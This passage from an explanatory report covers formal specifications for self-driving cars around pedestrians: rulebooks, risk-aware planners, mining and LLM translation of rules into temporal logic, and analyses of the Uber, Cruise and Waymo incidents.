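| Stays in the lane without a collision | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

This is again a weighted sum, but here the number of levels determines the weights. The two lower rules add up to at most 27, so they can never outweigh a collision.

Halder and colleagues also found standard STL robustness unsuitable because it records only the worst moment. A car that leaves its lane and returns can have the same score as one that leaves by the same distance and never returns. They instead combine the size of a violation with its duration. When they used duration alone, the simulated car drove off the road to make way for an ambulance and did not return.

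In 1,750 simulated scenarios with 12 ranked rules, the planner took 0.38 seconds on average to find a path. The usual method took 4.9 seconds on average and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. The simulated car replans every 0.2 seconds, so the planner would need to be about twice as fast to keep up on a road. The collision rule in these tests had only two levels, hit or no hit, so if a collision was unavoidable, that rule did not favor paths with a slower impact.

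### Ranking paths when people may do several things

The planner of Halder and colleagues assumes that everyone else keeps a constant velocity. A pedestrian at the kerb may wait or cross, and the choice may depend on the car. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, notes that a car slowing down near a crosswalk can make a pedestrian more likely to cross. Wongpiromsarn, who also worked on the original rulebooks and *ScenicRules*, therefore evaluates each path against the range of responses it might cause. Each rule gets a risk measure, which turns the range of possible violations into one number, and a threshold. The new violation score is:

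max(risk − threshold, 0)

The choice of risk measure matters. Suppose a path has a 1% chance of a 10,000-joule collision with a pedestrian and a 99% chance of no contact.

| Risk measure | Meaning | Risk of this path |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Average over all outcomes | 100 J |
| Worst case | The worst possible outcome | 10,000 J |
| Value at risk, 95% | The level that 95% of outcomes do not exceed | 0 J |
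| Conditional value at risk, 95% | Average of the worst 5% of outcomes | 2,000 J |

Under value at risk, this path complies perfectly, even though the car hits someone in one drive out of a hundred. If the threshold is 200 J, the path also complies under expected value.

Other planners published in 2026 handle the same uncertainty differently. *Efficient Hybrid Hard–Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (2026) separates safety rules that the planner may not relax from traffic rules that it may. According to the paper, planning only for the most likely behaviour can be unsafe, while planning for the worst can delay the car needlessly. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair*, criticise methods that relax rules only in the car's own interest. When no plan meets all the rules, their planner computes the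 trade-offs among the objectives of everyone involved, and it gives a probabilistic guarantee on how often the car will violate its STL rules. They tested it in two driving scenarios. Researchers have also begun to combine uncertainty with a strict ranking of rules, as in "Autonomous driving with priority-ordered STL specifications under multimodal uncertainty", a June 2026 paper cited in *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026).

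### Who sets the order and the thresholds?

The order of the rules can determine whom the car hits. In an experiment by Censi and colleagues, the planner's input showed two vehicles suddenly appearing 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at only 3.5 m/s², so it could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane because that gave it more distance to slow down. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's fault above other collisions, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side at a higher speed.

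The same ranking could be dangerous for pedestrians. If someone steps out illegally and the car can avoid them only by scraping a parked car, it would be at fault for the scrape but might not be for hitting the pedestrian. Under this ranking, the car should then hit the pedestrian, unless a rule about harm to people ranks above both. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top but consider the rest of the order open to discussion.

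Censi and colleagues argue that the rules on safety and liability should be set in national or global regulations after public debate, not by engineers alone. Manufacturers could then extend the official rulebook by ranking rules it leaves unranked, merging rules of equal rank, or adding rules at the bottom. They prove that none of these changes can reverse a preference already in the official rulebook, although adding a rule anywhere else can. Writing a complete rulebook would take considerable work. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, and the company estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals".

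A regulator who fixed only the order of the rules would leave much of the decision open. Driving anywhere near people carries some risk. If the top rule minimised this risk without a threshold, the car would do best to stay parked, and no lower rule could change that. Wongpiromsarn uses thresholds partly for this reason. All paths below the threshold count as equally acceptable, so the car can use the lower rules to choose among them. The threshold determines how much danger to pedestrians the car may accept to make progress or keep its passengers comfortable. Developers can set thresholds by hand or learn them from data, but a regulator would need to know their values as well as the order of the rules.

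### Every position comes from the simulator

Each rule in *ScenicRules* is a Python function that receives the results of a finished simulation. These include everyone's true position, so the benchmark can test a complete driving system, including its detector. The function for the acknowledgment rule can also look up where everyone was a few seconds later, which a car on the road would have to forecast. The car would also have to get its list of people from perception, so Rule 1 could not exclude a path through someone the detector had missed.

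## Inferring specifications from driving data and written rules

A rule about pedestrians needs numbers, such as the minimum distance a car must keep from them. When nobody knows the right number, engineers can try to infer it from how people or machines already behave, which researchers call specification mining. *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications* (Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues, 2022) describes the results as "likely system properties", so a mined rule is an informed guess. Seshia and colleagues similarly proposed inferring an approximate specification for the detector. The alternative is to write every formula by hand, which *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) calls notoriously challenging and error-prone.

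### Filling in the blanks

Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2013), in *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, developed a mining method for the control software in cars, whose requirements are often vague or unknown. An engineer supplies a template, which is an STL formula with blanks in place of some numbers, and a simulation of the system. The software then repeats three steps:

1. It fills in the blanks with the strictest values that all the simulated runs so far satisfy.
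2. It uses falsification to search for a run that violates the resulting formula.
3. If it finds one, it adds that run to the collection and returns to the first step. If not, it stops and reports the formula.

The running example is a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The engineers want the car never to exceed 120 mph and the engine never to exceed 4,500 revolutions per minute. Simulation shows that the car breaks both limits, but not which limits it keeps. To find those, the engineers replace the two numbers with blanks. If the car's top speed in the first few runs is 110 mph, the first candidate is "always at most 110 mph". If a search for faster runs then finds one that reaches 126 mph, the candidate becomes "always at most 126 mph", and the search continues.

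The values in the formula have to fit the data tightly, because "the speed is always at most a million mph" is true of the car but useless. Finding tight values is fast when changing a number in one direction always makes the formula easier to satisfy, as raising a speed limit does. The software can then halve the range at each step, so it finds a limit between 0 and 200 mph to the nearest 0.1 mph in 11 steps instead of trying 2,000 values.

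The final formula is not proven, since the search may have missed a violation. Jin and colleagues argue that it is still probably close to the real limit, because an extensive search could not disprove it.

When engineers test a car against a specification, a counterexample means that something is wrong with the car, but in mining it means that the candidate rule was too strict, and the mining software relaxes the rule until the car complies. If the car's control software has a bug, the mined rule will allow it. Mining can still reveal a bug if a person reads the mined rule and notices that it is not what the designers intended. Jin and colleagues found a bug this way in an industrial model of an engine's air supply, and a designer confirmed it.

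### Three careful drivers and a careless one

Suppose an engineer has recordings of three cars passing pedestrians, with smallest distances of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.9 m. The template is:

G ( distance ≥ p )

Every value of p up to 0.9 m fits all three recordings. A rule with 0.1 m, for example, would fit but would also allow passes much closer than any recorded. Bartocci and colleagues call this risk over-generalisation and recommend values at the edge of the range that fits. The mined rule is therefore "always at least 0.9 m".

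A fourth driver then passes a pedestrian at 0.3 m. The software treats this recording like the others, so the rule becomes "always at least 0.3 m". More recordings can lower the number but never raise it. If one of them contains a collision, the rule becomes "always at least 0 m", which every possible drive satisfies.

The engineer could ignore the closest 1% of passes so that one careless driver doesn't set the rule. But this would also discard the pass of a driver who crept by someone 0.3 m away in a narrow alley, and it would keep a bad habit shared by 5% of drivers. The engineer would have to justify choosing 1% instead of 2%, and that choice is again a decision about how people should drive.

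Adding speed to the template would help with the alley, but it would also require another choice. Suppose the three original cars passed at constant speeds of 40, 30 and 15 km/h respectively, and the new template is "whenever the car is closer than d to a pedestrian, its speed is at most v". Several pairs of values for d and v are then equally tight.

| Closer than this (d) | Speed at most (v) |
|---|---|
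| 0.9 m | 0 km/h |
| 1.4 m | 15 km/h |
| 2.1 m | 30 km/h |
| Any distance | 40 km/h |

All four rules fit the recordings. The first would stop a car from creeping through the alley, and the last is just a speed limit. The recordings don't show which one a city should choose.

Recorded human driving also rules out the second step of Jin and colleagues' method, which is to run the simulation again and search for a violation. Bartocci and colleagues call this active mining. An engineer with a fixed set of recordings can only do passive mining, and has to wait for another driver's behavior to show that the rule was too strict.

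### Learning from bad examples

The fourth recording is more useful if someone labels it as bad driving. The rule must then accept the three good passes and reject the bad one, so p must be above 0.3 m and at most 0.9 m. An engineer might choose the midpoint, 0.6 m. More bad examples can now make the rule stricter. If someone labels a pass at 0.7 m as bad, p must be above 0.7 m.

A mined rule can describe correct driving instead of typical driving only because these labels record a person's judgement of which drives were correct. Labelling a drive is easier than writing a formula, since most people can recognise a dangerous pass without being able to say at what distance it became dangerous. But people can disagree about such cases, as the judges in the rulebook experiments did.

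With labelled examples, software can also learn the structure of the formula, so the engineer doesn't need to supply a template. In *A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data*, Nenzi, Silvetti and colleagues (2017) do this in two steps. An evolutionary algorithm changes and recombines formulas, keeping those that best separate the good examples from the bad. A statistical method then adjusts the numbers in the formulas. They designed the method for small, noisy datasets labelled by experts, and tested it on the movements of ships and on patients' breathing. Other methods in the survey by Bartocci and colleagues build the formula as a decision tree or try candidate formulas systematically.

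A formula whose structure is learned from data can depend on a coincidence. If all the bad passes in a small dataset happened at night and all the good ones by day, "the headlights are always off" would separate them perfectly. A person reading this formula would reject it at once, though a more plausible coincidence would be harder to notice. Being able to read the result is an advantage of mining a formula over training a neural network on the same examples.

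Software can also sort unlabelled recordings into groups of similar behaviour and infer a rule for each group. With enough recordings, it might find one group of drivers who slow down near pedestrians and another who don't. The inferred rules would describe how each group drives, but would not show which group the car should imitate.

### What ordinary driving leaves out

The most important cases are the least likely to appear in recordings. The designers of RSS estimate that human driving results in about one fatal accident per million hours. At that rate, 10,000 hours of recordings have about a 1% chance of including one. Near-accidents are more common, but *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* describes safety-critical interactions as rare in recorded driving. Crossing scenes were also scarce in the public data it used, so its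 main experiments on crossings and turns use a few dozen cases.

A rule mined from driving recordings can be dangerous if the recordings contain no emergencies. Suppose the hardest braking in the recordings is 3 m/s². The tightest rule that fits them is "always brake at 3 m/s² or less", which would forbid the car from braking at 6 m/s² when a child runs out. A car that followed this rule could hit the child, even though the rule describes the recordings accurately.

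The recordings may also omit people the perception system missed. If a car passed such a person at 0.4 m, the mined rule would be stricter than the real driving justified.

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by choosing a number for its effects instead of copying it from drivers. The role-typed study gives an example with vehicles on highways. It trained a driving planner on 1,121 generated dangerous scenes, each with a safe response for the car. The planner failed in 34.0% of the critical test scenes, by causing a collision or leaving the road. The study then added a rule that the car in the training scenes must keep 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle in front, starting shortly after the danger appears, and repeated the training. Failures fell to 26.7%, but the planner's progress in ordinary traffic fell by a further 2.6% of the distance that the recorded drivers covered.

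This result shows the rule's benefits and drawbacks, which counting drivers' habits would not reveal. Someone still has to decide whether the benefits justify the drawbacks. The experiment included no pedestrians, and the balance could be quite different for them.

### Translating written rules

Traffic laws, unlike recordings, state what drivers should do, and several groups have used language models to try to translate them into logic. *TR2MTL* (2024) translates traffic rules into metric temporal logic, a relative of STL that also puts time limits on "always" and "eventually". Its dataset contains 50 pairs of rules and formulas, based on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and German law. Some rules include exceptions, such as the right of way of emergency vehicles, but the dataset covers unusual situations in little detail.

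In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often translations of written requirements into formulas are correct. They built a benchmark of 28,880 requirements in English and Chinese from six fields, including autonomous driving, and trained a small language model on part of it. About 73% of the requirements need a calculation, such as converting "half an hour" to 1,800 seconds. The model passes these calculations to ordinary software and then assembles the formula. A translation counts as correct only if the whole formula matches the reference answer.

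An automatic comparison can reject a good formula because of a harmless difference, such as calling a quantity "rotational speed" instead of "rpm", so people also judged 100 random cases in each language.

| Model | English, automatic | English, judged by people | Chinese, automatic | Chinese, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 53% | 47% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% | 27% | 51% |
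| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 53% | 27% | 49% |

ReasonSTL's large lead in the automatic comparison almost disappears when people judge the formulas, so most of that lead probably came from matching the benchmark's wording. With only 100 cases, the remaining differences are too small to rank the models. All three translated about half the requirements correctly, and they did about as well on roughly 200 requirements that people wrote without templates. On an older benchmark with more artificial sentences, a simpler version of ReasonSTL scored 81%. Newer general-purpose models may do better on both benchmarks.

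### Formulas that are valid but wrong

Ye and colleagues examined 75 incorrect formulas written by another model, GPT-5.4. In 40% of them, the model had treated a lasting condition as a momentary event. For example, it translated "if the current surges past 75 amperes" as a rule about the moment the current crosses 75 amperes, but the requirement applies for as long as the current is above that level.

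The same mistake could be deadly in a rule such as "if the distance to a pedestrian drops below 5 m, the car must brake". If the formula applies only at the moment the distance crosses 5 m, it does not require braking for a pedestrian who appears from behind a van at 4 m, because the measured distance never crossed the threshold.

ReasonSTL itself applied "always" to too little of one requirement. The requirement was that an antenna's angle stay under 1.2 degrees throughout a manoeuvre and that, whenever it exceeded 0.8 degrees, it fall below 0.5 degrees within 15 seconds. The model's formula applied "always" only to the first part, so the second part applied only at the very start. The same mistake in the rule "always, if a person steps onto the crossing, the car stops within two seconds" would mean that it protected only someone who stepped onto the crossing at the first moment of the drive.

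Both formulas follow the grammar of STL, so a syntax check would accept them. Even the reference answers contain errors. One requirement allowed a robot arm to be up to 5 cm from its target, but the reference formula allowed only 5 mm in each direction. Ye and colleagues found this error by hand, after checking only a sample of the benchmark. They describe ReasonSTL as a drafting assistant and want experts to review each formula and compare its assumptions with the real system before anyone uses it.

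### A pedestrian crossing in logic

The role-typed study also uses language models to write STL, but its formulas describe test scenarios. Each clause has an owner, either the car or an "attacker", and the software may change only the owner's movements to satisfy that clause. For pedestrians who cross the road, the authors wrote a specification themselves. Its main clauses are:

| Clause | Owner | Meaning |
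|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Pedestrian | Comes within 0.5 m of the middle of the car's lane, ahead of the car, and would be hit if the car didn't react |
| Avoidable | Pedestrian | On entering the car's path, leaves enough room for the car to stop by braking at 4.5 m/s² |
| Walking speed | Pedestrian | Stays below 3 m/s |
| Staying clear | Car | Stays more than 0.5 m behind the pedestrian along the lane, and more than 5 cm from their outline |

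The second clause uses a simplified RSS formula with a response time of 0.8 seconds, so at 50 km/h it requires about 32 m of room for a pedestrian at walking pace. The scenario is therefore dangerous but fair to the car. The car may react only 0.6 seconds after the pedestrian's whole outline is on the road.

These clauses would make a poor rule for everyday driving. A careful driver slows down for someone about to step off the kerb, but the car in this scenario must not react yet. It may then come to just over half a metre from the person, and must stay behind them for the rest of the five-second scene even if they have already left the road. The authors set the numbers by hand while trying the specifications on scenes from public driving data. With the final version, 15% of attempts on nuScenes scenes produced a valid crossing scenario.

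### Letting a language model draft the scenario

For new types of scenario, a language model drafts the specification from a description in English. A program called a type checker then checks the draft for five kinds of error. For example, it rejects a draft that uses an unknown quantity or an impossible acceleration, or that lets the car react before the danger is visible. The model receives a list of the errors and has up to three attempts to correct them.

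Six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, made 698 attempts at this in total. The type checker rejected 111 of the first drafts, 61 of which could not run. These 111 drafts led to 3 valid scenarios without corrections and 15 with them. Overall, 152 attempts (22%) produced a valid scenario.

A scenario counted as valid if it passed separate checks that the authors had written beforehand from the definitions of each crash type, so this figure is not the share of correct formulas. A correct specification can fail the checks because the chosen street doesn't suit it, and a flawed one can pass. Luck also played a large part. In 75 cases, at least one of two drafts for the same description and scene succeeded, and in 52 of those the other draft failed.

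The type checker missed the cause of most failures. In 408 of the 543 invalid attempts that got past it, the software could not satisfy a clause about staying on the road. Typically, the draft required a crossing or turning road user to stay within the car's own road from the start. This makes sense for a car braking in front, but a pedestrian usually starts on the sidewalk. The paper's own crossing specification has no such clause for the pedestrian.

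In a further test with one model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 of 16 attempts at a pedestrian crash scenario were valid, all in the same scene. In the one that the paper illustrates, the pedestrian crosses and the car brakes in time. The scenario passes the independent checks but violates the specification that the model drafted for it, which the authors trace to the clause about staying on the road. They describe no step in which a person reads the drafts before the software uses them. A reader who knew that pedestrians often step onto the road from beside it would probably have noticed the mistake.

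## Four failures on the road read as failures of specification

Accident investigations show which assumptions about pedestrians failed on real streets. Self-driving cars hit people in Tempe, San Francisco and Santa Monica, and Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. For each case, we can ask which written requirement would have forbidden what the car did, and whether the car could have checked that requirement while driving. Investigators and manufacturers have established much of what the cars did, but that a better specification would have helped is an interpretation. Four cases also can't show how often self-driving cars crash, or whether they crash more often than human drivers do.

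### Tempe: a pedestrian the software never called a pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The table is based on the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

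| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stands still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stands still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stands still | None |
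| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stands still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It did not include crossing the road among the possible goals of a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from the person's movement, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg.

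A rule that covered only objects the software labeled as pedestrians would therefore have held throughout the crash. A rule against hitting any object would have covered her, but the car would have violated it only at the moment of impact. A useful requirement had to be one the car would violate earlier. One candidate is that the software must keep an object's past positions when its label changes, which the car could have checked without knowing what the object was. A rule that objects cannot vanish from the middle of the road could also have exposed the problem from 5.2 seconds before impact.

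Another candidate requirement is that the car must allow for people crossing anywhere. Uber had good reason to include this, because it trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they had encountered jaywalkers during tests. Arizona law required Herzberg to yield, but it also required drivers to take due care to avoid any pedestrian on any roadway. An environment model without jaywalkers accounts only for the pedestrian's duty to yield.

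Uber made both changes after the crash. When it simulated the crash with newer software, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The result supports the changes but doesn't show how much each one contributed, because the new software also classified her correctly.

### Why the Uber car did not brake

The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and increase braking by no more than 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 m to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. To stop in time, the software therefore had to recognise the danger at least 2.1 seconds before impact. Its latest prediction at that point was that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. A perception contract derived from these braking limits would have ruled out that prediction, but the car could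 not have checked the contract without knowing where Herzberg was actually going.

By the time the software detected the danger, avoiding the pedestrian required harder braking than it allowed. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in case of a false alarm, because it was worried about braking violently for no reason. After that second, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. If the collision was unavoidable, the car would slow down gradually and alert the operator.

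The missing requirement is that a car must brake hard to reduce its speed even when it can't avoid a collision. RSS as written lacks this requirement too. The car could have checked the requirement by comparing its predicted collision with its braking command. Uber later removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe, and let the braking build up four times as fast. With these changes and the same 7 m/s² limit, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 23 mph instead of 39 mph if it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact and its brakes had responded instantly.

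Volvo had built the car with its own emergency brake, but this was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, the brake avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they probably overstate how well the brake would have worked.

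The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It listed contributing factors including Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, but it did not call the crash a failure of specification.

The operator still belongs in a specification, as part of the environment model. Uber's design was safe only if an attentive person took over in an emergency. The operator looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and the car gave her no alert when it began to hold back its brakes. The car already had a camera pointing at her, so it could have checked the assumption that she was attentive. Uber's later test cars sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds.

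### San Francisco: what a car must do after contact

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m).

Much of the technical evidence comes from Cruise or firms it hired. The engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed Cruise's dealings with regulators. Koopman (2024), who analysed both reports, notes that the published version of Exponent's report is redacted. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors.

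Exponent concluded that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked the pedestrian and the other car before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent also concluded the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. Cruise told regulators that the car "braked aggressively", but according to Carrier Management's summary of Exponent's findings, it slowed only marginally, a fraction of a second before it hit the pedestrian.

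A reasonable specification might therefore have permitted the first contact, since no car can allow for a person flying into its lane at any moment. The dragging is different because the car had already stopped and could have stayed where it was.

Cruise's software had a rule for what to do after a collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car would either stay still or pull out of traffic, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case the software misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact and directed the car to pull over. It also failed to detect that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

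"Always no collision" can't forbid the dragging, because the first contact had already violated it. Adding "after contact, stop within two seconds" would not be enough either. The robotaxi did stop, so if it stopped in time it would have met that requirement before it dragged her. The car also has to stay still:

G ( contact → F[0, 2] ( v = 0 until clear ) )

The formula requires the car to stop within two seconds of any contact and then stay still until the area around and beneath it is clear. In standard STL, "until" also requires that the area eventually become clear, so a car that waited forever because the area never cleared would violate the formula. Engineers could fix this with a weaker form of "until" that allows endless waiting.

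The Cruise car could have checked the first half of this rule, because it had registered a collision and the rule does not depend on whether the impact was frontal or from the side. Checking that the road was "clear" would have been harder. Most of the woman's body was outside the laser scanner's view. Her feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track her. An empty list of pedestrians was therefore no evidence that the road was clear. A car with these sensors would have to wait for a person to confirm that the road was clear, either at the scene or through the cameras.

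A car that stays put after every scraped mirror will block traffic and may get hit again. Cruise tried to limit this disruption in its design. Engineers could let the car pull over after a minor collision with another vehicle, but they should require positive evidence that nobody is near the wheels. The car would then stay stopped even if it misjudged the type of impact. Similarly, the Quinn Emanuel report, quoted in IoT World Today's *Cruise under DOJ investigation following published report on self driving taxi accident*, concludes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

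A severity score needs the same care, because the rulebook measures based on kinetic energy would be very low for the dragging. A 75 kg person pulled along at 3 m/s has only about 0.3 kJ of kinetic energy, however far the car drags them. A rule against moving with a person under the car would need a different measure, such as the distance moved.

In 2017, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, had already listed behaviour after a crash among 12 safety elements for developers to consider. The list was voluntary, and NTSB criticised it for not detailing how developers should meet the elements.

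Road testing would be slow to reveal the gap. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and reported that, with the update, the car would have stayed still. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, according to the state, the company had not disclosed the dragging when it met officials the morning after the crash.

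### Santa Monica: a child between stopped cars

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. The most detailed official account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which is still preliminary.

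NHTSA first described the girl as running out from behind a double-parked SUV. According to the NTSB, the vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. She got out of the fifth car in the queue and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front. A specification that requires slowing down beside parked cars might not cover a queue.

The robotaxi was coming the other way at 17 mph. The speed limit was 25 mph, but the car had left a 15 mph school zone about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. It braked and was travelling at less than 6 mph when it hit her, according to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026).

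Waymo said that, according to its own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If that driver also started at 17 mph and braked at the same 7 m/s² as the robotaxi, they would have begun braking about 0.3 seconds later. The comparison is therefore evidence that the robotaxi reacted quickly, but it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have approached the queue more slowly.

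Driving about 2 mph slower could have prevented the collision. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. The robotaxi's fell by at least 17² − 6² = 253 before contact, but stopping from 15 mph requires a fall of only 15² = 225. A car that started braking at the same point from 15 mph would have stopped just short of her. This rough estimate uses rounded speeds and ignores the girl's movement. She came from the robotaxi's left and it hit her with its front right corner, so she had almost crossed its path.

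The robotaxi was within the speed limit, so a requirement to obey posted limits would not have prevented the collision. The missing requirement would be something like "when passing stopped vehicles near a school at drop-off time, drive slowly enough to stop for a child who steps out". The car can check its speed, the time, its distance from the school and whether there is a queue, though not whether a child is hidden between two vehicles. Engineers would still have to choose how fast to assume a hidden child might move, as they do for any hidden pedestrian, and a cautious choice would slow traffic outside every school.

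NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). It also planned to examine the car's intended behaviour around school zones. Investigators can sensibly ask whether a car was cautious enough, but an engineer can't program "appropriate caution" without turning it into speeds and distances.

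Its investigation also covers what the car did after the impact, which was roughly what the rule in the previous example requires. The robotaxi stopped almost immediately in its lane, and a remote assistant called 911 and later directed it to the kerb, where it waited for the police. In March 2026, NTSB listed the crash as still under investigation, and news reports that mentioned NHTSA's investigation in November gave no outcome.

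### School buses: a clear rule that the cars broke

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. This law protects children whom drivers may not be able to see, like the girl in Santa Monica, but its condition is something that drivers can see. It also fits easily into logic:

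G ( stopped for a bus with active signals → v = 0 until the signals are off )

Waymo's cars broke this rule repeatedly in 2025. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases, including one in which a student was still in the road. Atlanta's public schools reported six. None of these cars hit anyone, so the specification "always no collision" held in every case.

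Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by NHTSA. The cars had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After a car stopped for a school bus, the software would classify the car as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on.

Expressed as a rulebook, the software ranked "do not obstruct priority vehicles" above "stay stopped for a school bus", and Waymo's remedy reversed that order. The feature had existed earlier, but Waymo says it began causing cars to pass buses only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' behavior. The wrong ranking had apparently been harmless as long as the predictions were good.

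Testing the older software on ordinary roads might therefore have found nothing wrong. Dreossi and colleagues' technique of replacing a component with one that is always wrong could have revealed the problem, because the car should stay stopped whatever the prediction software reports about the bus. The car also had the information it needed to check the rule, since it had already stopped for the bus and the signals were still on.

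Waymo updated all its affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, in December. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, fewer than the number of cases the two school districts reported, although not every case led to a citation. The reports in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) go back to May, so some of the Atlanta cases may predate the August release and have another cause.

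### After the software update

At least one later violation happened for a different reason. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), also preliminary.

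The ranking of the rules can't prevent this, because the car acted on a false report that the rule did not apply. Engineers could forbid a remote answer from overriding a stop arm that the car itself detects. That would help if the car had detected the arm correctly, but NTSB's account does not establish that it had. It would also leave the car stuck whenever its software mistook something else for a stop arm. The same problem could arise in the San Francisco example, where a person would have to confirm that the road is clear. A specification that relies on a remote assistant must also state what the assistant has to be able to see before answering.

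On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo reported that the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA had closed its original investigation that same week, EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* reports. The new investigation is meant to establish why the later incidents happened. The cause may be the same fault, wrong answers by remote assistants, or something else.

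Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a car can pass a school bus illegally without getting a citation, and few school buses run during the summer holidays.

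## How laws and test procedures state the requirement

NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo's robotaxi in Santa Monica showed "appropriate caution". A law can use open-ended terms like this and leave someone to judge each case, or it can specify an exact test, such as a dummy crossing a track at a given speed. US vehicle safety standards specify exact tests because the Motor Vehicle Safety Act requires objective, measurable terms, as the carmakers' association Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) points out in comments to NHTSA. The UN rules on automated driving that governments adopted in June 2026 mostly use open-ended terms.

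### A pedestrian clause for roads without pedestrians

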